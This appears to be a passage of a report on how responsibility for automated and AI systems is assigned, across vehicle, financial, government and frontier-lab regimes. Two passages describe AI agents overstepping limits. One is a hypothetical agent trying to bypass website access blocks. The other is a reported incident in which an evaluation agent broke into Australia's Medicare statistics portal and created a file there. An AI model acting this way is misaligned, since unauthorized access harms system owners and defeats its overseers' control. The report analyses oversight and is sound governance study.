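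A system is likely to be least reliable while its developer is still testing it, so excluding supervised tests leaves a serious gap. The NTSB's recommendation to Arizona fits the Tempe case better. Under it, every developer would apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers, and a group of experts would evaluate the application. Uber probably wouldn't have known if a driver was watching television, and the experts could have asked how it would find out.

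Uber's later changes suggest that the experts could have insisted on better safeguards without ending the tests. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that the factory braking could stay on. However, these tests were far more modest, running on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

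The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California. A national requirement would also make it harder for a company to avoid one state's checks by moving its vehicles to another state.

### Faults among suppliers

Holding one company responsible for a self-driving car may hide faults in its suppliers' products. The car may combine one firm's sensors with another's maps and a third's braking system. If the regulator deals only with the responsible company, a supplier whose sensor fails in the rain may never have to explain the failure publicly, and other car makers may keep buying the sensor.

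The usual reply is that the company can recover its costs from the supplier, under their contract or in court. This is a good answer to who should pay, because an injured cyclist should not have to work out which of a dozen firms wrote the faulty code, and the company chose its suppliers and can demand tests and warranties from them. The Act takes this approach to traffic infractions. The company escapes sanctions if a licensed operator's failure appears to be the whole cause, but there is no such exception for a supplier's failure.

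Recovering money may not reveal what went wrong. The two firms may settle privately, as Uber did with Herzberg's family, and a small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays or explains anything. The Act partly addresses this through inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, who will look for causes without assigning blame. They will be able to require information from anyone, including suppliers, and must report their findings to the Secretary of State.

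Inspectors will usually arrive after an incident, and they can learn little from a supplier that kept no records. The regulator could therefore ask the entity, before authorising a vehicle, for a list of the firms that supply each safety-critical part and for contracts that require those firms to keep test data and report defects. The entity would still be responsible for the whole vehicle, but it could no longer claim that it did not know what was in it.

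## Named officials and impact assessments in government and finance

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company is normally responsible for a self-driving car. British financial regulation goes further and holds individual managers responsible for their part of a firm. Governments that automate their own decisions have relied more on impact assessments, which officials complete before a system goes into use. Individual responsibility for managers and impact assessments have both existed for several years, so there is some evidence of how organisations treat them.

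### The Senior Managers Regime

In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that top British bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were collective. The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime.

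A statement of responsibilities describes what each senior manager answers for. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms also keep a map of the whole firm that shows who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. A regulator can compare the statements with the map to look for areas that nobody covers, or that two managers each believe the other covers.

A regulator must approve a person as fit for the post before a firm can add their name to the map. It looks at the person's honesty, competence and finances. If the firm later breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that rule before it took effect.

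Of the six conditions for an established line of responsibility, the regime best meets those that require a named person who knows and accepts the role, and a forum that can judge them. It is weaker on whether that person understands the systems, because the regulators approve a manager for a post and not for each system the firm later buys. The "reasonable steps" test also leaves Matthias's responsibility gap open, because a manager who took every sensible precaution does not have to answer for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

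Regulators have seldom punished senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case most relevant to AI involves TSB, which moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers from past IT cases that boards and senior managers must think carefully about what a new AI tool is for.

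The small number of sanctions may mean that managers have become more careful, or that carelessness is hard to prove. According to the UK Government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), detailed requirements went into legislation because confidence in regulators was low after the financial crisis. The Treasury has since consulted on lighter rules, including requiring advance approval for fewer posts. This would save firms time, but the regulator would lose the chance to examine people taking up the exempted posts before anything goes wrong.

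### Reasonable steps when the system is an AI

The FCA holds that the regime already covers AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the FCA's April 2026 response to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which pointed to a 2024 document on how existing rules, including those for senior managers, apply to AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reports that David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI.

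The committee had wanted more detail. Its report of 20 January 2026 found that three quarters of British financial firms were using AI and concluded that the regulators' approach gave them "little practical clarity", as quoted in HFW's *AI in financial services*. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

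The hardest question is what counts as reasonable steps when a model changes every week and contains parts the firm does not control. FD Capital notes that the FCA has acknowledged this difficulty and that no enforcement case on AI has yet set a precedent. Some firms object that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect such understanding.

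Both sides have a point, because "understanding" a model could mean tracing how it reaches each answer or knowing what it does and how it is controlled. Few people, if any, can trace how a large model reaches each answer, and a rule that required this would in effect ban the model. But the head of a lending department can know which decisions the model makes, how often it has been wrong, which customers it refuses most and who can switch it off. She can also require each new version to pass the same tests as the last one before it goes live. Guidance that listed such steps would help honest managers as well as regulators, since even a careful manager cannot currently be sure that she has done enough.

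### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses an automated system's likely effects to decide how senior the approving official must be. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, covers software that makes or supports decisions about people's rights or interests, such as whether someone may enter the country or receive a benefit. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

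The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Officials answer them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system they built. They must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The details requested include the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme and the lines of accountability within the department.

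The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. Answers about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169, with the most points for data (55) and impact on people (52). Answers about safeguards and consultation add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. The final score is then:

- the raw score, if the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum
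- the raw score less 15 per cent, if the mitigation score is 80 per cent or more

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The last two columns below follow the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Likely impact | May the system decide alone? | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Yes | None |
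| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | No, a person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | No, a person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The impact levels reserve senior officials' time for the systems that could do the most harm, but a small change in score can remove several safeguards at once. A system with a raw score of 95, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. It then needs neither the deputy head's approval nor a person to make the final decision. The department may have earned those points by consulting widely and protecting privacy, which are good practices but do not replace a person who can overrule a wrong refusal.

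The scoring of unknown answers is also odd, because officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that knows little about its data may end up at a lower level than one that has studied its data and found problems. Scoring unknown risks at the highest value would give officials a reason to investigate them.

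At the lower impact levels, no senior official has to approve a system. One assessment published by the Government of Canada, for a machine-learning system used in employment insurance work, listed "None" under both staff training and approval to operate. Requiring neither may be sensible for a minor tool, but the department itself answers the questions that determine whether the tool is minor. Peer review by outside experts, which is required at Level II and above, provides some check.

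There seems to be little independent evidence of whether departments comply. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) reports that the employment and transportation agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have all assessed systems in this way. These examples do not show how accurate the answers were, or how many systems went without an assessment. In the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that departments were unsure when to publish their assessments and did not always consider properly why they were automating a decision.

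In the fall of 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each impact assessment and sign a report confirming compliance before launch. The aim stated in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that nobody had been verifying it systematically. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, and its instructions now require departments to approve their assessments as well as complete them. Such a signature makes one official responsible for the answers in an assessment, but someone outside the department would still need to test a sample of them.

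### Australia and the tax office audit

The Robodebt scheme gave Australia reason to want checks on automated decisions. From 2016, it compared welfare payments with annual tax records and demanded that people repay supposed overpayments. The calculations were unsound, but people who could not disprove a debt had to pay it. According to *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025), the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government had relied on it without having anyone verify the results.

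The Australian Government now has an AI assessment tool whose guidance on accountability covers a system's life cycle. During design, an agency considers whether the official with the legal power to decide will be able to override the AI. In operation, it considers what that official needs to know about the system's limits and what record will exist of the official's own reasoning. If the use changes, the agency considers how to reassess and test the system. A Robodebt official would have struggled with the operation stage because there was no human reasoning to record.

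A separate policy, in effect since September 2024, required each agency to name an accountable official by 30 November that year. An agency could choose one person, the chair of a committee, or several officials who split the duties. A second version, from December 2025, requires an accountable owner and an entry in an internal register for each use of AI within its scope. It also calls for a board or senior executive to oversee high-risk uses, and for regular reviews of those uses. Naming an owner for each use is an improvement because an official responsible for all of an agency's AI may not know what a particular model does.

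An audit by the Australian National Audit Office, published in February 2025, shows how large the distance can be between such rules and practice. The auditors examined the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use in May 2024. Thirteen of them took some action without a person, and seven of those selected taxpayers' cases for compliance action. The auditors looked at the records of all 43 models and studied in more detail the 14 that the office had put into use since July 2023. Among their findings were:

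- 32 of the 43 models (74 per cent) had no completed data ethics assessment.
- Roles were not clearly defined for four of the 14 recent models.
- There was no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring the performance of the 14 models.
- Of 33 design documents for these models, 15 showed no evidence of approval, yet staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 had been "reviewed and accepted".

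The first figure slightly overstates the breach, because since January 2022 the office's own rule had required assessments only for new or significantly changed models. But only ten of the 22 models that were certainly new had one. The tax office had also set up a panel in 2021 to resolve difficult ethical questions, but it had never met by April 2024.

The mismatch over the design documents is the most useful finding for a monitor, because the checklists alone showed a perfect record. The tax office said it may have recorded some approvals elsewhere, so the designs may still have been reviewed. But nobody could show who had approved them, which would be a serious problem after a mistake.

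The auditors also struggled to learn what AI the office had, which matters because a system missing from the office's list would not be assessed before use. In September 2024 the office told them that it had listed all its uses of AI. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. It had retired the original models by then, but it later told the auditors that it was using commercial software with AI for similar work.

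The tax office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to define who is accountable for each model. The audit covered one agency, and the auditors examined governance and records but did not test in depth how the models behaved. The audit therefore cannot show how many taxpayers, if any, suffered because assessments were missing.

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and security in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the requirements. The other six each failed some, with risks ranging from poor control over the algorithm's effects to bias and unauthorised access. The Court chose the nine itself, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all government algorithms.

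Its later survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), was broader but less detailed. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organisations supplied these figures themselves, so the true number of systems could well be higher, as the Australian case suggests.

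The Australian and Dutch figures are not directly comparable because the auditors asked different questions, but both show that agencies often do not assess a system even when instructed to. An agency could make assessments harder to skip by having its technical staff keep a system locked until its assessment is complete, as in the benefits example.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union is turning several of these practices into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to decide claims to public benefits, choose job applicants or score people's credit. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

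Article 17 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to have a quality management system. This must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for matters such as testing, data and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 14 requires the AI system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

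Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The oversight requirement covers both authority and capacity, and Romanchuk and Bondar found that a person can have one without the other. At the invented benefits agency, appointing the senior caseworker as overseer would not be enough, because her screen did not show her the documents she needed.

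Constantino argues that oversight duties must bind deployers as well as developers, although Article 14 could be read as concerning developers alone. His reason is that oversight requires both a stop button and someone trained to press it. He accepts that settling how the two articles fit together will take time and perhaps a court case.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives a hiring example of a problem that Article 26 will have to address. An employee in a personnel department uses software that rates applicants. Nobody has trained her in its limits, her managers encourage her to use it for every post, and she has no time to read the applications herself. If a rejected candidate asks for reasons, she can honestly reply that the software seemed the fairest method available. That answer is worthless, and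 the managers whose choices about training and time produced the situation owe the candidate no answer. An inspector should therefore ask both who the overseer is and who decided how long the overseer has for each case.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights assessment before the first use of a system. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

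- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including who is in charge and how people can complain

An honest answer to the last item would have revealed that the benefits agent received complaints about itself. But the deployer writes the assessment and then notifies a supervisory authority of the results. The authority does not have to approve them, so Article 27, unlike Canada's Level IV, does not require approval before deployment. The value of Article 27 will depend on whether authorities read the assessments and question the weak ones.

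The high-risk duties are not yet binding. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

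### When every agent has an owner

Named managers, Canadian impact assessments and most of the AI Act's duties each cover one system or one area of responsibility. A bank may soon run hundreds of AI agents that affect the same customers. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, argue that every agent in such a group can pass its own checks while the group does something unacceptable.

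Their main example is a simulation of 200 programs that decide on loans. The applicants come from two groups that are equally creditworthy on average, but one group has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so the programs' estimates for its members are less certain. Each program lowers an applicant's score according to this uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

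Each of the bank's 200 programs approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. The check on each program tests whether it treats applicants with the same score alike, and every program passes every time. Meanwhile, all 200 become more cautious in response to a shared signal about the bank's losses.

Suppose two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.40. The simulation sets uncertainty at 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. With caution at 0.3, the scores are 0.51 and 0.405, so both get a loan. If caution rises to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.275, and the applicant with the thin file is refused although nothing about her has changed.

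Over 400 steps, the difference between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, averaged across 20 runs, and no check failed. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall difference and restricted the most cautious programs, the difference stayed at 5.2 points. The monitor received the true figure immediately and without error, which a real bank could not count on. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the result as an illustration and do not claim that the effect would be the same size in real lending.

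The simulation is weaker evidence of a joint effect than it first appears, because each program penalises thin files by itself. Anyone who had compared approval rates for a single program would have noticed the difference. The check that failed tested only consistency. The paper does not simulate owners or what they would say. It defines "accountability non-compositionality" as a case in which no component or owner can explain or answer for the joint outcome, and argues that such cases will arise.

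Suppose a bank has three agents, each with a named owner. The fraud agent follows its rules and freezes a customer's account after an unusual purchase. Her loan payment then fails, and the collections agent correctly records it as late. The credit agent sees the late payment and cuts her borrowing limit, as its rules require. The purchase was genuine, so the customer has lost credit because of a false alarm. All three owners can show that their agent followed its rules, but nobody decided that a false alarm should damage a customer's credit. Checking each agent's approval rates would not reveal this, because the harm comes from the sequence of their actions.

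The paper proposes assigning owners to outcomes as well as to agents. A bank would keep a register of its agents, record how they depend on one another, and monitor results across the whole group. A named person would be responsible for each collective outcome. In the example, someone would be responsible for what happens to a customer after a false fraud alarm, and could halt all three agents and reverse their decisions. The researchers do not think a bank could instead prove in advance that no gaps exist, because the general problem is too hard to compute for large systems. They have not tested their proposal in a working bank, and they acknowledge that a bank evaluating its own governance has an incentive to find that it works.

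The Senior Managers Regime already provides part of this remedy. A manager whose statement of responsibilities covers all retail lending answers for the combined effect of the agents in that area, whether or not their individual owners do. But in the example, the fraud agent might belong to a different senior manager, so neither manager's statement would cover all of the harm. Making the chief executive responsible would formally close this gap, but the chief executive is less likely than anyone below to notice one customer's frozen account. A regulator could ask firms to trace a few customers' cases through all their agents before launch, and to name one manager for every sequence of agents that spans more than one manager's area.

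## Responsibility inside companies that build advanced AI

British regulators approve a bank's senior managers one by one, but nobody does this for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies mostly decide for themselves who is responsible for what. Banks and many other firms divide these duties using a scheme called the "three lines of defence". The European Union's code for advanced models and the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 both closely resemble this scheme.

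### Three lines and a board

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts the scheme for AI developers. It has four groups, and the first three are the "lines":

- Owners run the work that creates the risk. In a research lab, the leader of each project answers for its risks to more senior managers and finally to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this top role, because that can dilute responsibility.
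- Challengers are the risk, legal and compliance staff. They give the owners expert help and question whether their safeguards work. A chief risk officer leads the risk team.
- Internal auditors check the work of both groups. They are employees, but they are independent of management and report directly to the board.
- The board delegates the work, receives the reports and can replace the chief executive. Its outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need the auditors as a separate source.

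A hypothetical example shows how the groups interact. A developer wants to sell an agent that browses the web and runs code. The project leader is responsible for the risk that the agent will break into websites. In 2,000 trial tasks, her team caught the agent trying to get round an access block 12 times (0.6 per cent of tasks). She calls the risk low and recommends release.

The chief risk officer's team asks for the full records and finds that websites refused the agent something in only 150 of the tasks. The agent had therefore tried to get round 8 per cent of the refusals it met. If customers gave it a million tasks a day with the same mix of websites, it would make about 6,000 such attempts daily.

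The project leader adds a filter and runs 1,000 new trials on websites that refuse access, and the agent gets past none of them. The risk team points out that a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent on such websites could still produce this result. At a million tasks a day, that rate would lead to about 225 break-ins. They agree to start with 10,000 tasks a day, which would reduce the break-ins to about two, and to monitor every refusal.

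The internal auditor then checks whether the filter is switched on, whether an alarm at night reaches somebody who can stop the agent, and why the risk team withdrew its objection. She finds that the filter protects the customers' version but not the copy the company's researchers use. She tells the board's risk committee, which has the internal copy fixed before the chief scientific officer signs the release.

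This only worked because the risk team saw the records. Schuett reviews several criticisms of the scheme, including that challengers may not realise they see only what the owners choose to show them. They may also lack the skills to question the owners, or work so closely with people seeking profits that they come to share their appetite for risk. Another criticism is that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge.

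The scheme also doesn't specify who can block the agent's release. The chief risk officer can object and take her objection to the board, but a company may still let the chief scientific officer release the agent anyway. A developer should decide beforehand who can block a release and who, if anyone, can overrule that decision.

There is little evidence that the scheme reduces risk, though it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. The nearest evidence is a small survey of perceptions that covers only internal audit. In it, 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany reported that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did. Schuett bases his own case for the scheme on plausibility, and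 in 2022 he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted it.

### The EU Code of Practice

Schuett's groups reappear almost unchanged in the EU's code, written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". One of its commitments requires a developer to divide up four responsibilities:

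| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
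| Assurance | Tell the board whether the safeguards are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assessors where appropriate |

These duties must extend to the board, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The Code presumes that a company has met the requirement if it follows the last column, but it can choose a different arrangement that suits its structure. Smaller developers may use simpler arrangements.

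The Code bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or products. Otherwise, the person checking a release might have a bonus that depends on it. The Code also makes the company's leadership responsible for ensuring that people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team cannot test a large model if it has to borrow chips from the researchers it is checking. Companies also commit to letting staff challenge decisions and to not retaliating against those who report concerns.

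The company sends two documents to the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, but does not need the Office's approval for either. Its safety framework describes, among other things, how it has allocated responsibility. Its report on the particular model explains the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and finish it up to 15 business days later.

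The Office can therefore look for gaps in the chart, as a financial regulator does with a bank's map of responsibilities. The chart would not show whether the risk officer had objected to a release and been overruled, so the Office would have to ask. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, access to models or a recall. Developers may also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that they comply with the Act.

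### California and New York

American state law is much less specific about roles. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying out its safety processes, but the Act does not require a risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee. A company with a rather weak structure could comply as long as it described that structure honestly and kept to it.

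SB 53 is more specific about how warnings must reach a company's leaders. The company must give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the managers responsible for the risk. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

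New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have made each developer designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which is closer to Wallach's idea of an identifiable line of responsibility. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks.

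New York's law sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days, so New York's office may learn of an incident sooner. But New York's law lacks California's channel for staff reports, so a Californian board is more likely to hear an engineer's concerns before an incident happens.

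### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

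The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
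2. An internal team ensures that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish audit reports, and does not say what a board committee must do about a serious problem. Its text suggests that turning the four steps into law over time may make sense.

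The accord calls for controls but, unlike the EU Code, does not call for an executive who is responsible for each risk. A company could therefore keep its promise and still have no particular person to question when a control failed. The internal team also need not be independent of the managers it checks. The commitment to a board committee is stronger because it lets auditors report to people who can overrule management.

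Little is publicly known about what the signatories have done since signing the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That sets a deadline for one of the four layers and means somebody in government is now asking about it. There seems to be no public account yet of a signatory creating a board committee or an internal team because of the accord. Some already had similar bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so a monitor would need to ask what had changed.

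### How outsiders grade the companies

The fullest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. The grades below come from the index's scorecard, and the last column gives the criticism most relevant to responsibility.

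| Developer | Governance grade | Overall grade | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | It weakened its commitment to pause development |
| OpenAI | C | C | Its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | It is unclear who can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | It enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines its whistleblowing policy |
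| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | It publishes no governance structure |
| Z.ai | F | D- | It has no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel |
| xAI | F | F | No procedure connects a breached safety threshold to the decision to release |
| DeepSeek | F | F | It publishes no governance structure |
| Mistral | F | F | It publishes no governance structure |

The criticisms are more useful than the letters. The criticisms of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are about the same weakness as in the hypothetical release decision: the people who challenge a release may be unable to stop it.

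The grades rest on limited evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the reviewers relied largely on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond, so their low grades may partly reflect secrecy. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so it is hard to know how much they disagreed.

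The institute's governance grade may also cover less than its name suggests. In the 2025 index, three of the four governance indicators concerned whistleblowing and the fourth concerned company structure. The 2026 edition again has four indicators, and its comments on Meta and Z.ai suggest a similar emphasis. A B in governance is therefore weak evidence that a company has a capable owner for every risk.

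Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, objected that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection may be fair for indicators that assume the developer keeps control of its model, but it is weak when applied to responsibility for releases. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it matters even more who approved the release.

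SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Its governance criteria are closer to the three lines because they cover who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits the company and what the board oversees. In July 2025, SaferAI gave overall scores of 35 per cent to Anthropic, 33 to OpenAI, 22 to Meta, 20 to Google DeepMind and 18 to xAI. These scores predate the accord and California's law.

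SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree on the top two companies but rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Both rate companies mostly on what they have written down, so the hypothetical benefits agency, which had a named person in every row of its chart, might have scored quite well.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia provides a test of these arrangements. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal evaluation in which an AI agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, gives this sequence in Australian time:

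- 19 June (18 June in the United States): the agent fails to get non-public data from a federal health institute, then breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It reads parts of internal program files and creates a small test file on the server.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
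- 11 September: staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the vulnerability is real.

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The harm was small, as the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal held no individual private or financial data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

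Under the three lines model, the manager who ran the evaluation owned the risk and should have had to explain, first to the executive in charge of research, why an agent with fewer safeguards could reach live government websites and why nobody noticed what it had done. The challengers should have asked about these risks before the evaluation began. Based on evidence gathered up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. An internal auditor could have tested whether the company would notice a break-in by planting a fake one in the agent's records and timing how long the company took to find it.

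Notifying the victim should be a separate responsibility, and the best person to hold it is the executive in charge of security incidents. That executive needs the authority to contact an affected organisation without waiting for the researchers' consent. At OpenAI, the executive should have explained the incident first to the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, who could fix the vulnerability, and then to Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator, because the agent had approached several agencies' websites. OpenAI's board should have heard in August, when it could still have asked why nobody had contacted the Australian government.

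Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. That reason has some merit, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and repeated false warnings would waste their time and make them likely to ignore later ones. But the portal stayed vulnerable while OpenAI investigated, and another intruder might have found the same way in. The company could have sent a short warning in August and its full findings later. Kwon conceded that it is better to tell people even when the information is partial, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

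Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian, adds that Kwon said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter. That may explain the choice of mailbox, since security researchers routinely report flaws in other people's websites that way. But OpenAI's own agent had exploited this flaw, so the company owed an account of its conduct as well as a description of the bug.

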